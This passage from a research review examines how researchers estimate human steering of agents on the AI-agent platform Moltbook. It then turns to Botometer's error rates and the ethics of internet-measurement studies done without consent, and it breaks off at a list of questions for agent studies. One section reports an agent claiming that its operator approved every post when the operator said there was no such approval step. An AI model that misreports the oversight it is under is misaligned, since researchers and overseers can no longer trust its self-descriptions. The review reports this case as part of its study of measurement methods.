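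The 36.9% is also puzzling, because the paper's main result is that 54.8% of authors are irregular. The comparison should presumably be between 87.7% and 54.8%, which is still a large difference but a much smaller one.

The paper also gives two accounts of which agents should have come back first. In the test, regular agents return late because their operators have to notice the outage and log them in again. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and so resumed before people did. Li counts both in favour of the method, though they rest on opposite assumptions. Moltbook had reset all the tokens, so every agent needed a person to log it in again. How soon an agent returned depended on how attentive its operator was, and an attentive operator may still leave the writing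 to the agent.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes agents look irregular. If an agent posts exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, it might have 60 four-hour gaps and one longer gap. Its coefficient would be 0 without the shutdown, but 1.09 if the longer gap lasts 44 hours and 1.61 if it lasts 68. Either value puts this perfectly regular agent in the human-influenced category. The paper's methods mention removing gaps of under a second, but not removing the shutdown.

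This could explain the result of the test. Agents that post within hours of a restart were probably on the site before it went down, so their record includes the long gap, which raises their score whether or not anyone is prompting them. Agents that joined later don't have the gap. The 87.7% may simply be the share of early returners whose history included the shutdown. Li has published the code and derived data, so someone could check this by calculating each agent's coefficient separately for the periods before and after the shutdown.

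Long gaps of any kind have a similar effect, so the results depend on how long the researcher watches. In three-day windows, the autonomous share was 9.2% around the end of January, 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. Over the whole fortnight, it was 15.3%. Li found that extending the observation from ten days to fourteen lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points. This happened because agents that had looked regular paused or changed pace, though new arrivals almost offset the drop.

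Li also compared timing with two other possible signs of human influence: content, such as promotional language or reports of a completed task, and the profile of the owner's X account. Neither was associated with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li first says these signals should correlate with human influence, then interprets their lack of correlation with timing as a sign that each captures a different dimension of that influence. That is possible, since an operator can put advertisements on a timer or ask for a poem on a whim. But then the shutdown is the only real evidence that irregular timing means a human was involved.

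### Tracing six viral themes

Li's best-known claim is that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. For each of six themes, Li searched for keywords, found the first post or comment that contained one, and looked up its author's timing category. Li then compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share before and after | Fall | Li's verdict |
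|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Not stated | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 0.43% to 0.06% | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 17.2% to 4.4% | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
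| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% to 0.48% | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

A theme counted as human-seeded if either its first author had a coefficient above 1.0 or its share fell by more than half. The only other verdicts were "platform-suggested" and "mixed", so no theme could be classified as autonomous.

Li emphasises that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first authors could be classified, and only 15.3% of all classifiable authors are autonomous. If four classifiable authors were picked at random, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was autonomous, so the finding could easily be due to chance.

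The first author to use a keyword may also have had no effect on the theme's spread. The keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, written on the day Moltbook launched. Li considers the post too sophisticated for an agent and more like careful human composition, but current language models write such posts easily.

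The falls after the shutdown may have other causes. A theme's share drops whenever other content grows faster, and promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% across the shutdown. New users also tend to talk about a site's novelty in its first days. Li attributes the fall in "my human" to a disruption to the platform's suggestions, and the falls in the consciousness and Crustafarianism themes to the loss of human effort. But the skill file also suggested discussing agent life, so a disruption to the suggestions would explain the fall in the consciousness theme just as well.

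People may still have started most of these themes. Li cites better evidence for that from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Tracing a screenshot to its source is slow, but it can settle individual cases that a timing category can't.

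In an author's note, Li says that the paper went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI coding tools, and that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges that the method can't tell manipulation from testing, collaboration or art, and that the proper way to validate it would be a controlled experiment with agents of known status. Moving the thresholds by 0.1 in either direction didn't change the pattern, which suggests that it doesn't depend on their exact values, but this check doesn't test the assumption that irregular timing indicates a person.

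### Other estimates

Lai and colleagues also used timing to pick out agents that ran on a schedule, and got nearly the opposite result. They took the logarithm of each gap between an agent's posts or comments, then calculated the median distance of these values from their median. An agent passed if this distance was no more than 1.0. With natural logarithms, this means at least half the gaps must be within a factor of about 2.7 of the median gap, while the rest can be any length. A single long pause, such as the shutdown, therefore hardly affects whether an agent passes.

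Agent B, with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, scores 0.35 and would easily pass Lai and colleagues' newer rule if it had the ten posts or comments they require. Li's rule classifies the same agent as human-influenced. The newer rule is so lenient that an account posting at completely random moments, at a constant average rate, would typically score about 0.77 and pass. The rule screens out the most erratic accounts, but passing it is weak evidence that an agent posts on a schedule.

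Of the 38,199 accounts that met the other conditions, 30,076 (79%) passed, a much higher share than the 15.3% that Li calls autonomous. Part of the difference comes from the conditions, since Lai and colleagues had already removed accounts with repeated silences of more than a week. Most of it probably comes from the rules themselves.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), a study of how agents share skills on Moltbook, estimates that humans steer only 15 to 20% of active posters, based on posting patterns and what agents' profiles disclose. Published estimates of human involvement on Moltbook therefore range from about a sixth of the accounts studied to more than half. Nobody has tested any of these methods on agents whose operators had said how they ran them, so the error rates are unknown and the totals can't be corrected for them.

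Timing is more useful for ruling out explanations. A person can't be typing the posts of an account that posts several times a second. Lewis uses timing this way, selecting three agents whose machine signatures rule out puppeteering and then reading their posts closely. This is evidence against a person writing each post by hand, but someone could still be steering the agent through a detailed persona file, or using a script to send text written the day before.

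### Time of day

Zhang and colleagues took the business-hours peaks in their data as a sign that people run most agents interactively, because programs, unlike people, can run around the clock.

A daily cycle in posting suggests that people are involved somehow, but not necessarily that they are prompting the agents. Many operators run OpenClaw on a home computer, which may be off or asleep at night. Agents that react to the feed will also post more when it is busy, so a minority of steered accounts could cause the same cycle in the rest.

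Gautam and colleagues attribute the full archive's much flatter curve to automation. Each hour of the day has between 3.45% and 5.34% of the posts, where an even spread would give 4.17%. They also attribute a slight rise between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC to the time zones of operators who start agent sessions.

The quietest hour has 3.45% of posts, so 24 times that, or 83%, could be a constant background. At most 17% of posts could then follow a human day that drops to zero at night. That 17% is an upper limit on steering only if all the operators sleep at the same time. Operators in Asia, Europe and the Americas would post during each other's nights, and dictated posts on a timer would form part of the constant background. The archive's collection limit may also have flattened the curve.

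Analysing agents individually avoids mixing time zones. Price and colleagues plotted the daily activity of the 20 most active agents in their data and found that all 20 had significantly uneven activity, with several active mainly in windows of two to six hours. However, an agent could be included after only 24 hours, so one that ran for a day and a half and posted in two bursts would appear to have a regular daily schedule. The statistical test also assumes that each post or comment is independent of the last, which isn't true of agents that work in bursts.

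Price and colleagues suggest that activity spread widely over the day is consistent with interactive use, whereas Gautam and colleagues take an even spread as a sign of automation. A better test would be whether an agent is inactive at the same hours for several weeks. Even this test would not distinguish a sleeping operator from a laptop in sleep mode.

### What one operator said

Researchers can instead ask the operator and the agent. Lai and colleagues interviewed an operator they call User H, who works in construction and business leadership in Asia, and then had the agent answer questions about itself. The agent said that it couldn't post replies on Moltbook or X without User H's approval, and that this approval made its agency possible.

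User H told the researchers that the system had no such approval step. The agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. At one point it started repeating its wording and giving identical replies to different posts, which User H called "a complete loss of individuality".

The agent had claimed more human control than there was. It may have been describing a principle in its configuration as if it were a working feature. Anyone who estimates human steering from what agents disclose about themselves, as *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* partly does, would have classed this one as closely supervised. The timing of its posts would have been better evidence that there was no approval step, but it would not have shown that User H had also supplied a persona file and source material, as the agent said.

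Operators' accounts also have weaknesses. People forget what they changed, and someone who secretly wrote a famous post has a reason not to admit it. Moltbook keeps no public record of whether an operator drafted or edited a post, so Lai and colleagues couldn't check what their interviewees told them.

Researchers can also make claims that hold whether a human or an agent produced the text. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied which accounts produced most of Moltbook's statements about AI identity. One account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the study didn't verify that every account was non-human. The study therefore limits its findings to text that its coding scheme flagged as agent-like, and makes no claim about how machines differ from people.

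## Error rates in labelling accounts: what bot research on human platforms found

Researchers who studied Twitter, now called X, looked for automated accounts, or "social bots", on a site for people, which is the opposite of the problem facing those who study Moltbook. From 2014 their main tool was Botometer, a free service from Indiana University that scored how bot-like an account was. The live service ended in June 2023, and most of this research is now dated. It is still useful because critics tested Botometer on accounts whose real status they knew or could find out, so they could measure how often it was wrong.

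### How Botometer scored an account

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They began with about 15,000 known bots and 16,000 known humans from an earlier dataset. For each account they calculated 1,150 features, including its follower count, the gaps between its tweets, its choice of words and its place in the retweet network. They used these features to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote on whether an account is a bot. The votes produce a score from 0 to 1.

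The scores were tested using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The AUC was 0.95 on held-back accounts from the same dataset. It fell to 0.85 on a newer set, for which four volunteers had labelled 3,000 accounts by hand. The volunteers had examples but no precise instructions, and when two of them labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time.

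Counting bots also requires a threshold score above which an account counts as a bot. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, then applied it to about 14 million active English-language accounts. Training on the hand-labelled accounts alone gave an estimate of up to 15% bots, and training on the older dataset alone gave 9%. The range shows the effect of the choice of training data rather than a margin of error.

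### From an observed share to a true share

Two error rates determine how far such a count can be trusted. Sensitivity is the share of real bots that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of real humans that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged accounts are a mixture of bots it caught and humans it got wrong:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

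Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Varol and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the humans and missed 11% of the bots in their labelled accounts (specificity 0.85, sensitivity 0.89). With those rates, it would flag 15% of accounts on a Twitter with no bots, so an observed bot share of 15% corrects to zero. An observed share of 9% corrects to a negative number, which is impossible.

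The accounts the volunteers labelled came in equal numbers from every score range, so they included more borderline cases than Twitter did, and the classifier probably made fewer mistakes on ordinary accounts. Varol and colleagues also suspected that some sophisticated bots had fooled the volunteers, in which case even 15% would be too low. Without error rates for the whole population, nobody can say how far off the estimate is, or in which direction.

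### Testing Botometer on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, analysed daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The sample included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly labelled bots, and accounts from a set that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, then applied a threshold of 0.76, which a published study of German party followers had used. Humans made up 41% of the accounts that scored above the threshold, and about 80% of the bots scored below it.

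For 100,000 accounts, those results work out roughly as follows:

| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 3,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Humans | 2,100 | 82,900 | 85,000 |

Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, but because there were almost six humans for every bot, humans made up two-fifths of the flagged accounts. It also flagged only about 5% of all accounts, although 15% were bots. A study can therefore underestimate the number of bots and still mislabel thousands of people as bots.

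The error rates also varied between groups. When the humans were German politicians, 76% of flagged accounts were human and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots. Correcting that result with the error rates from the full set would give an estimated share of bots of 22%, but the actual share was 15%. Over three months, 27.2% of the openly labelled bots had scores on both sides of the threshold, so a study's list of bots depended partly on the day it ran.

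### Checking accounts that studies had counted as bots

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) repeated the study of German party followers, which had reported 9.9% bots in 2017. Using the same threshold, they got 51.8% in May 2019. They then inspected every 2,500th flagged account by hand, 109 in total, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once, and others had been inactive for months or had shared a score from a mobile game.

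They then obtained the list of 197,971 accounts labelled as bots in a study of vaccine-critical tweets and sampled 132 of them. Eleven had since disappeared. Of the remaining 121 accounts, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. The other five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of research jobs.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following German parties is zero. Their sample can't support quite so strong a claim, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, which would be more than 7,000. Their main point still holds, even allowing for the missing accounts. If all 11 that had disappeared from the vaccine list were bots, 88% of that sample would still have been human.

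They also argue that this way of counting bots is circular, because the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the study is trying to find out. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of "bots" among party followers from 51.8% to 67%. The correction formula avoids this circularity because it doesn't require a guess about how common bots are. But it requires measuring sensitivity and specificity on similar accounts, which most studies did not do.

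### How Botometer's developers replied

In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020), Botometer's developers said they shared Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's concerns but objected that some of the supposed false positives could have been partly automated, because politicians' media teams often use scheduling tools. They also noted that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had left out suspended accounts, which could make Botometer look worse than it was.

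Rauchfleisch and Kaiser answered the first objection by checking all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. Only one account showed automation that could explain its score, a link that copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The objection about suspended accounts still stands, because nobody can inspect them.

The developers also released a new version, with a separate classifier for each type of bot. In tests on six sets of accounts, it raised average sensitivity from 42% to 84% and average precision from 52% to 64%, so on average more than a third of the flagged accounts were still human. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.99 for the released version. That figure comes from cross-validation, which tests a classifier on accounts from the same datasets it was trained on, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar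 ones.

In *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for researchers, the developers dismissed some of the criticism as cherry-picking and straw-man arguments. They also acknowledged the lack of ground truth (accounts whose real status is known) and advised researchers to validate their thresholds. A later guide from the team, *Social Bots* (2023), recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the setting under study and training a classifier on them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also recommend checking a substantial sample by hand, so the two sides largely agree on practical advice.

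### Bot detection since 2023

Botometer needed fresh data from Twitter's API. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) reports that when Twitter restricted access in 2023, public use of the tool fell from about 520 checks a day in June to none by early July. Its successor, Botometer X, bases its scores on data collected before June 2023, according to the notice in OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, so it doesn't cover accounts opened since. A literature review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), concludes that researchers are left with old datasets and can't reliably verify how well any detector works on X today.

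Language models can now produce convincing bot text at almost no cost. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested whether detectors could work without the text. A classifier that used only the account's history and profile, such as its age and follower count, had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used only text. Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to have human-like numbers of links, hashtags and mentions. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account classifier was essentially unaffected.

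The result may be too optimistic for current bots. The 2,432 accounts come from an old Twitter dataset in which 46% of the humans had a verified badge and almost none of the bots did, which makes the two groups unusually easy to separate. The edits followed simple rules, and Katyal notes that a real language model would also change the wording and structure.

### Correcting the 54.8%

The same formula applies to Li's finding, based on irregular post timing, that 54.8% of frequent posters on Moltbook were human-influenced. Here, sensitivity is the share of human-steered accounts that the method labels human-influenced. Specificity is the share of unattended agents that the method places in any other category, including "mixed".

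Nobody has measured these rates on Moltbook or any other agent platform, so the rates in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share of steered accounts | "Human-influenced" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 41% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 90% | 98% |

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the estimate is (0.548 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.56, so the errors nearly cancel out and Li's figure is about right. If specificity is only 0.5 and sensitivity stays at 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.048 ÷ 0.4 = 0.12, and four out of five accounts labelled "human-influenced" would be unattended agents. A specificity that low is plausible because the February shutdown, software faults and gaps in the data can all make an unattended agent look irregular.

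The usual margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. For a random sample of 9,838 authors, it would be about one percentage point either side of 54.8%, but the estimate ranges from 12% to 90% depending on the assumptions in the table. A small validation study would still leave a wide range. If researchers tested the method on 100 agents known to be unattended and found a specificity of 0.5, the margin of error on that rate would be about 0.1 either way. Even with sensitivity known to be 0.9, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 30%.

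### Looking for people among bots

Li points out that methods for separating bots from humans don't directly apply to a platform where every account is an agent. Account age, one of the strongest signals in Katyal's data, would have been useless in Li's because Moltbook had existed for only two weeks. Follower counts and profile details describe the whole account, so they don't show who wrote a particular post.

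The categories used on human platforms also don't fit Moltbook neatly. Varol and colleagues were unsure how to label "cyborgs", accounts that combine automation with human supervision, but could treat them as a complication. On Moltbook, almost every account is such a combination. Researchers have to decide how much human steering changes an account's label before they can measure an error rate, and a method might be good at detecting dictated posts but poor at detecting the influence of persona files.

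Labels are also harder to check by hand on Moltbook than on Twitter. Gallwitz and Kreil could compare a Twitter user's name and photograph with a hospital's website. Researchers can't check a Moltbook post that way, so they would need agents whose origin they already knew.

Bots were a minority on Twitter, so even if Botometer mislabelled only a small proportion of humans, they could make up a large share of the accounts it flagged. If human-steered accounts are common on Moltbook and specificity is reasonably high, labels for individual accounts could be more reliable there than Botometer's were on Twitter.

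Botometer's problem with sparse data does apply to Li's method. Botometer gave almost the highest possible bot score to any new account with a single tweet, apparently because it had so little data. Li's method accepts authors with five posts, which provide only four gaps for judging whether their timing is regular.

### When the label is wrong

The people Botometer wrongly flagged in the vaccine study included a trauma surgeon, a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization, all using their real names. On a public list of vaccine bots, they would have looked like part of a manipulation campaign. The risk of being wrongly flagged varied by group. In tests in May 2019, Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa.

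Being called a bot is also an insult. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of accusations on Twitter, found that people mostly used the word to deny that the other person was human. Botometer's developers warned users not to use its scores to attack people. Elmas studied cases where at least five people checked the same account on the same day. Accounts that mostly replied to others, often in long arguments, had the lowest typical bot scores, which suggests that many of the suspects were human. Of the 5,710 responses on Botometer's feedback form, 3,528 labelled the account human, and these respondents often said that they themselves were real people.

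On Moltbook, the damaging label is "human-influenced", because it can imply that an operator faked an agent's behaviour. Some agents' profiles lead to the operator's X account, so the accusation can reach an identifiable person. Li names the four accounts behind the mass commenting of early February and concludes that a single person controlled them. Their closely matched timing is good evidence of coordination. But Li also found that their comments were more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges runs "counter to the single-operator hypothesis" and could mean several operators. If so, Li has blamed each operator for the others' comments as well as their own.

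Gallwitz and Kreil argue that readers should ignore any claim about social bots that comes without a list of account IDs. Publishing such a list lets other researchers find mistakes, but it also makes the accusations public. The vaccine researchers instead shared their list privately with Gallwitz and Kreil, who could then check it. To identify the account holders, they searched Google, Facebook and LinkedIn and compared photographs. They then published the accounts' handles with comments on each. Clearing these people of being bots therefore meant investigating them and drawing attention to them.

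## How internet measurement research judges studies without consent

Internet measurement is the branch of computer science that studies networks by recording their traffic or sending test messages to the machines on them. Its researchers often work on strangers' computers without asking. Long before Moltbook existed, they had to decide when this is acceptable. Much of the debate has been about three projects: the takeover of a criminal network called Torpig in 2009, an unauthorised scan of the whole internet in 2012, and a censorship test called Encore, published in 2015.

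### Why researchers often can't ask

*Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) describes three obstacles to consent. Researchers may not know whose consent they need, may have no way to reach those people, and may struggle to explain technical risks to them. A team modeling traffic on a major internet link would have to find the millions of people whose messages cross it. A team studying a botnet, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control, would have to find hundreds of thousands of owners, who may not know their computers are infected.

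Asking for consent can also bias the result. People who know a researcher is about to send them a fake phishing email will probably read their email more carefully.

These obstacles are smaller on Moltbook. Researchers could contact many operators through X, and a study of public posts is easy to explain. But if researchers post a consent request on Moltbook, agents will read it before their operators do, and an agent might agree without its operator knowing. Operators who hear about the study might also rewrite their persona files because of it.

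Distance also makes it easy to forget that people are involved. *Bridging the Distance* points out that computer scientists who believe they aren't interacting with humans may not think of their work as human subjects research. Bailey and colleagues respond that harm to a machine usually reaches whoever owns, runs or relies on it. Their example is a smartphone, which may hold its owner's passwords, friends' and family members' addresses, and controls for home appliances. An agent that can read its operator's email and calendar puts a similar range of people at risk.

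### The Torpig takeover

Torpig was malicious software that stole passwords, bank logins and card numbers. Every 20 minutes, each infected computer sent what it had collected to the criminals' server. To find the server, the computer used a formula to generate a list of web addresses from the current date, then tried them in order. The criminals had not registered all the addresses in advance. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues worked out the formula, registered addresses that the computers would soon try, and set up their own server there (*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009). They controlled the botnet, the network of infected computers, for ten days, until the criminals changed the formula.

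In that time, about 182,800 infected computers sent the researchers almost 70 gigabytes of data, including the logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. This access also let the researchers count infected computers unusually well, because the computers sent nearly unique ID codes. They showed that the common method of counting IP addresses would have given 1.25 million, almost seven times as many.

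Stone-Gross and colleagues made it a rule to minimise harm to victims and to collect enough information to notify them. Their server acknowledged each message so that victims' computers wouldn't switch to a server run by the criminals. They considered sending a blank configuration file, which might have stopped some of the theft, but decided against it because they couldn't predict the effect on, say, a hospital's server. They encrypted the data and worked with internet providers, the FBI and the US Department of Defense to notify victims. With 410 institutions affected, they called notification "a monumental effort".

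The best defence of the takeover is that it probably made the victims safer, since the criminals would otherwise have received the same data. Researchers who download Moltbook posts can't use that defence, because they aren't protecting operators from a theft in progress.

Some of the team's actions went beyond its two rules. It ran 173,686 of the stolen passwords through a password-cracking program to see how strong they were, and cracked more than 40% within 75 minutes. The researchers already had these passwords, so the test exposed nothing new, but they didn't need the test to notify anyone. They also chose hosting companies known for ignoring abuse complaints. This kept the infected computers away from the criminals, but made it harder for an outsider with a valid objection to stop the study.

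The data also included information about people whose computers were not infected. One victim's computer sent 30 credit card numbers because the victim worked for a call centre and typed in customers' details.

Experts disagreed about this kind of research. *Ethics in Botnet Research* (Memon, 2009) summarises an April 2009 panel at which some people argued that researchers who follow the law are on the right path. The lawyer Aaron Burstein replied that the law probably requires less than ethics does. In *Have we Crossed the Line?*, presented at the same conference as the Torpig team's paper, Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009) warned security researchers against "becoming the very thing we deplore".

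### The Menlo Report

Burstein and Dittrich then joined a working group, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, that wrote *The Menlo Report* (2012). It takes the three principles of the Belmont Report (1979), which underlie US rules on medical and behavioural research, and applies them to research on computers and networks. It also adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest.

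| Principle | What researchers should do | Example in an agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people choose whether to take part, and consider those affected who aren't the subject of the research | Think about people whom agents mention, as well as operators |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits | Leave out details that could expose an operator |
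| Justice | Select subjects fairly, and spread burdens and benefits fairly | Have a better reason to study Moltbook than that it is easy to download |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for the consequences | Publish how the data was collected and whom to contact about it |

The working group says the justice principle means researchers shouldn't target a population for convenience. This is awkward for agent research, because convenience is a large part of why so many papers are about Moltbook.

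Under US rules, whether a study needs ethical scrutiny depends first on whether it has a human subject, as legally defined. The Menlo group's most important change was to propose that researchers instead consider whether a study could harm people, even if they are studying a machine. By that standard, an agent study can't avoid scrutiny just because a language model wrote all the posts.

The report doesn't require consent in every case. It repeats the four conditions under which US rules let an ethics board waive it:

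- The study involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The waiver won't harm their rights or welfare.
- The study couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will give subjects more information afterwards.

A board should judge the risk by comparing it with what people already experience in normal use, such as programs crashing or malware infecting their computers. Boards often also require researchers to notify people afterwards and destroy their data on request. A waiver of consent doesn't remove legal risk, since some laws require consent regardless of what a board decides. Using publicly readable data doesn't automatically exempt a study from review if the data can identify people.

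When the Department of Homeland Security asked for comments on a draft, EPIC (2012), a US privacy organisation, objected that the principles were non-binding and unenforceable and gave individuals few rights. It urged the department to follow federal privacy law instead. The working group proposed no way to enforce the principles, but researchers have still used them to shape their methods. In *An Extensive Evaluation of the Internet's Open Proxies*, a 2018 study of servers that relay strangers' web traffic, researchers did not ask the servers' operators for consent. They tested only servers that were already on public lists, recorded only their own traffic, and requested pages that governments were unlikely to censor, which removed most of the reasons an operator might have had to refuse.

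### The Internet Census 2012

Good intentions and careful safeguards may still not be enough to justify a study, as an anonymous project showed in 2012, the year of the Menlo Report. Many home routers and television boxes accepted an obvious login, such as "root" for both the username and the password, or no password at all. *Internet Census 2012* describes how the project's creator or creators installed a small program on about 420,000 of these devices without permission, and used them to scan every address on the internet at the time. They found 420 million addresses that responded repeatedly to this botnet, called Carna, and put all the data in the public domain.

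They took some steps to avoid harm. The program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when the device restarted, and came with a file that explained the project and gave a contact address. They ignored the traffic passing through the devices and avoided rare types of device, which might have been controlling industrial equipment.

The safeguards were weaker than they sound. Restarting a device removed the program, but the botnet searched for restarted devices every day and reinstalled it. An owner who didn't understand what was happening had no easy way to opt out. When a malicious botnet called Aidra began taking over the same devices, the census program switched off remote login to keep it out. This protected the devices but would also have locked out any owner who used remote login, at least until the next restart.

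CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego, established in *Carna botnet scans confirmed* (2013) that the botnet's scans had happened. It saw problems with using the data scientifically and "even more complex ethical issues" with using or collecting it. In *An ethical examination of the Internet Census 2012 dataset*, Dittrich, Karir and Carpenter (2014) acknowledge the project's efforts to limit harm but conclude that no academic ethics board would have approved it and that it broke computer trespass laws around the world.

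Like the devices in the census, Moltbook's database was open to outsiders in the site's first days, but the lack of a barrier did not amount to permission in either case. Anyone who now found a copy of the database's private conversations would also face CAIDA's question of whether to use data that someone else had obtained improperly.

### Encore

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) measured web censorship by using the browsers of people who hadn't agreed to help. Burnett and Feamster asked website owners to add one line of code to their pages. The code made each visitor's browser try to load a small item, such as an image, from another site and report whether it had loaded. If the item regularly failed to load in one country but loaded elsewhere, that country was probably blocking the other site.

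At least 17 website owners took part, and Encore collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries. The results confirmed that YouTube was blocked in Pakistan, Iran and China, and Twitter and Facebook in China and Iran. Other researchers had already reported this blocking, so the paper's main contribution was to show that the method worked.

The danger was that a government might punish someone because their browser had requested a forbidden page. Collection began in March 2014 with a list of more than 300 web addresses. Burnett and Feamster began discussing the ethics with a researcher at Oxford that month, but didn't cut the list to a few sites until 5 May. The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers already contacted routinely because many pages embedded their buttons or videos. These sites added little risk by Menlo's standard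 of normal use, but visitors' browsers had been requesting addresses from a longer list for at least six weeks before the cut.

Burnett and Feamster argue that consent was impractical because they would have had to explain web tracking in many languages and would have lost most of their measurements. They also argue that consent doesn't make anyone safer and could add risk, since people who agree to take part can't plausibly deny knowing about the request. That is a serious point, but consent also lets people refuse, and a visitor whom the police are already watching may know about a danger that the researchers don't. Burnett and Feamster add that such measurements become less risky as they become more common, but that doesn't help the people whose browsers made the first ones.

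SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the paper but printed a statement above it saying that the programme committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. The committee wanted future guidelines to rule out experiments that expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm absent informed consent". *No Encore for Encore?*, by Narayanan and Zevenbergen, examined the dispute. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, draws on that paper to summarise the committee's objections: users might face punishment without due process, most people living under censorship would probably not agree to take part, and the requests didn't reflect anything the user intended to do.

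### Who checks the ethics

SIGCOMM's 2015 rules required authors to consult their universities' ethics boards. The committee said it would have rejected the Encore paper without review if the researchers hadn't done so, but noted that the boards "did not flag the research as unethical". The boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton had both declined to review the study because they decided it wasn't human subjects research, so the committee was treating the absence of an ethics review as mild approval.

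The same could easily happen with agent studies. A board told only that a project collects text written by software may decide there is nothing to review. The Menlo working group warned that boards with little technical expertise might wrongly exempt risky studies, and it expected researchers to identify the risks themselves.

Conference papers also set an informal standard. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) reports on 16 researchers in a European measurement group. When guidelines were unclear, most relied on their own reasoning, their tools' documentation or informal norms. They found mentors and the ethics sections of papers at top conferences more useful than formal guidelines such as the Menlo Report, though they often found those sections inconsistent or performative. If agent researchers learn the same way, the first Moltbook papers will have a lot of influence,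 including those that dismiss the issue in a sentence by saying no humans were involved.

### For and against going ahead

The best argument for working without consent is that some important facts can't be learned from volunteers, because the people most likely to refuse are often the ones the public most needs to know about. If researchers had recorded only agents whose operators agreed, few of the thousands of attacks that Zhang and colleagues found on Moltbook would appear in the data. Operators who run scams could block research on scams by refusing consent. When the risk to everyone else is very small and researchers take steps to reduce it further, requiring consent could leave agents' operators less safe.

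The best argument against studies without consent is that researchers decide to take a risk that other people bear. Researchers gain publications, grants and promotion, while an operator or a website visitor may gain nothing and never learn that the study took place. Researchers therefore have a reason to underestimate the risk, and they may also be unable to foresee it. Bailey and colleagues describe a team at the University of Washington that was running captured botnet programs to study them. The team realised that even harmless-looking commands could make its copies attack other people's computers, so it cut off most of their outside connections and gave up part of the research. Data can also become more dangerous after publication, when someone combines it with another dataset and identifies the people in it.

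The objection is strongest when a study creates a new danger, as Encore's first list of addresses did. It is weaker when researchers only read what is already public, though copying and analysing public posts can still create risks for the people behind them. The argument in favour depends on the study producing knowledge worth having. If researchers can't tell human steering from agent behaviour but claim to have measured agents' autonomy, their study offers little benefit to weigh against even a small risk.

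### A test for agent studies

These arguments and precedents suggest five questions for a study of other people's agents:

1. Can the data really answer the research question?
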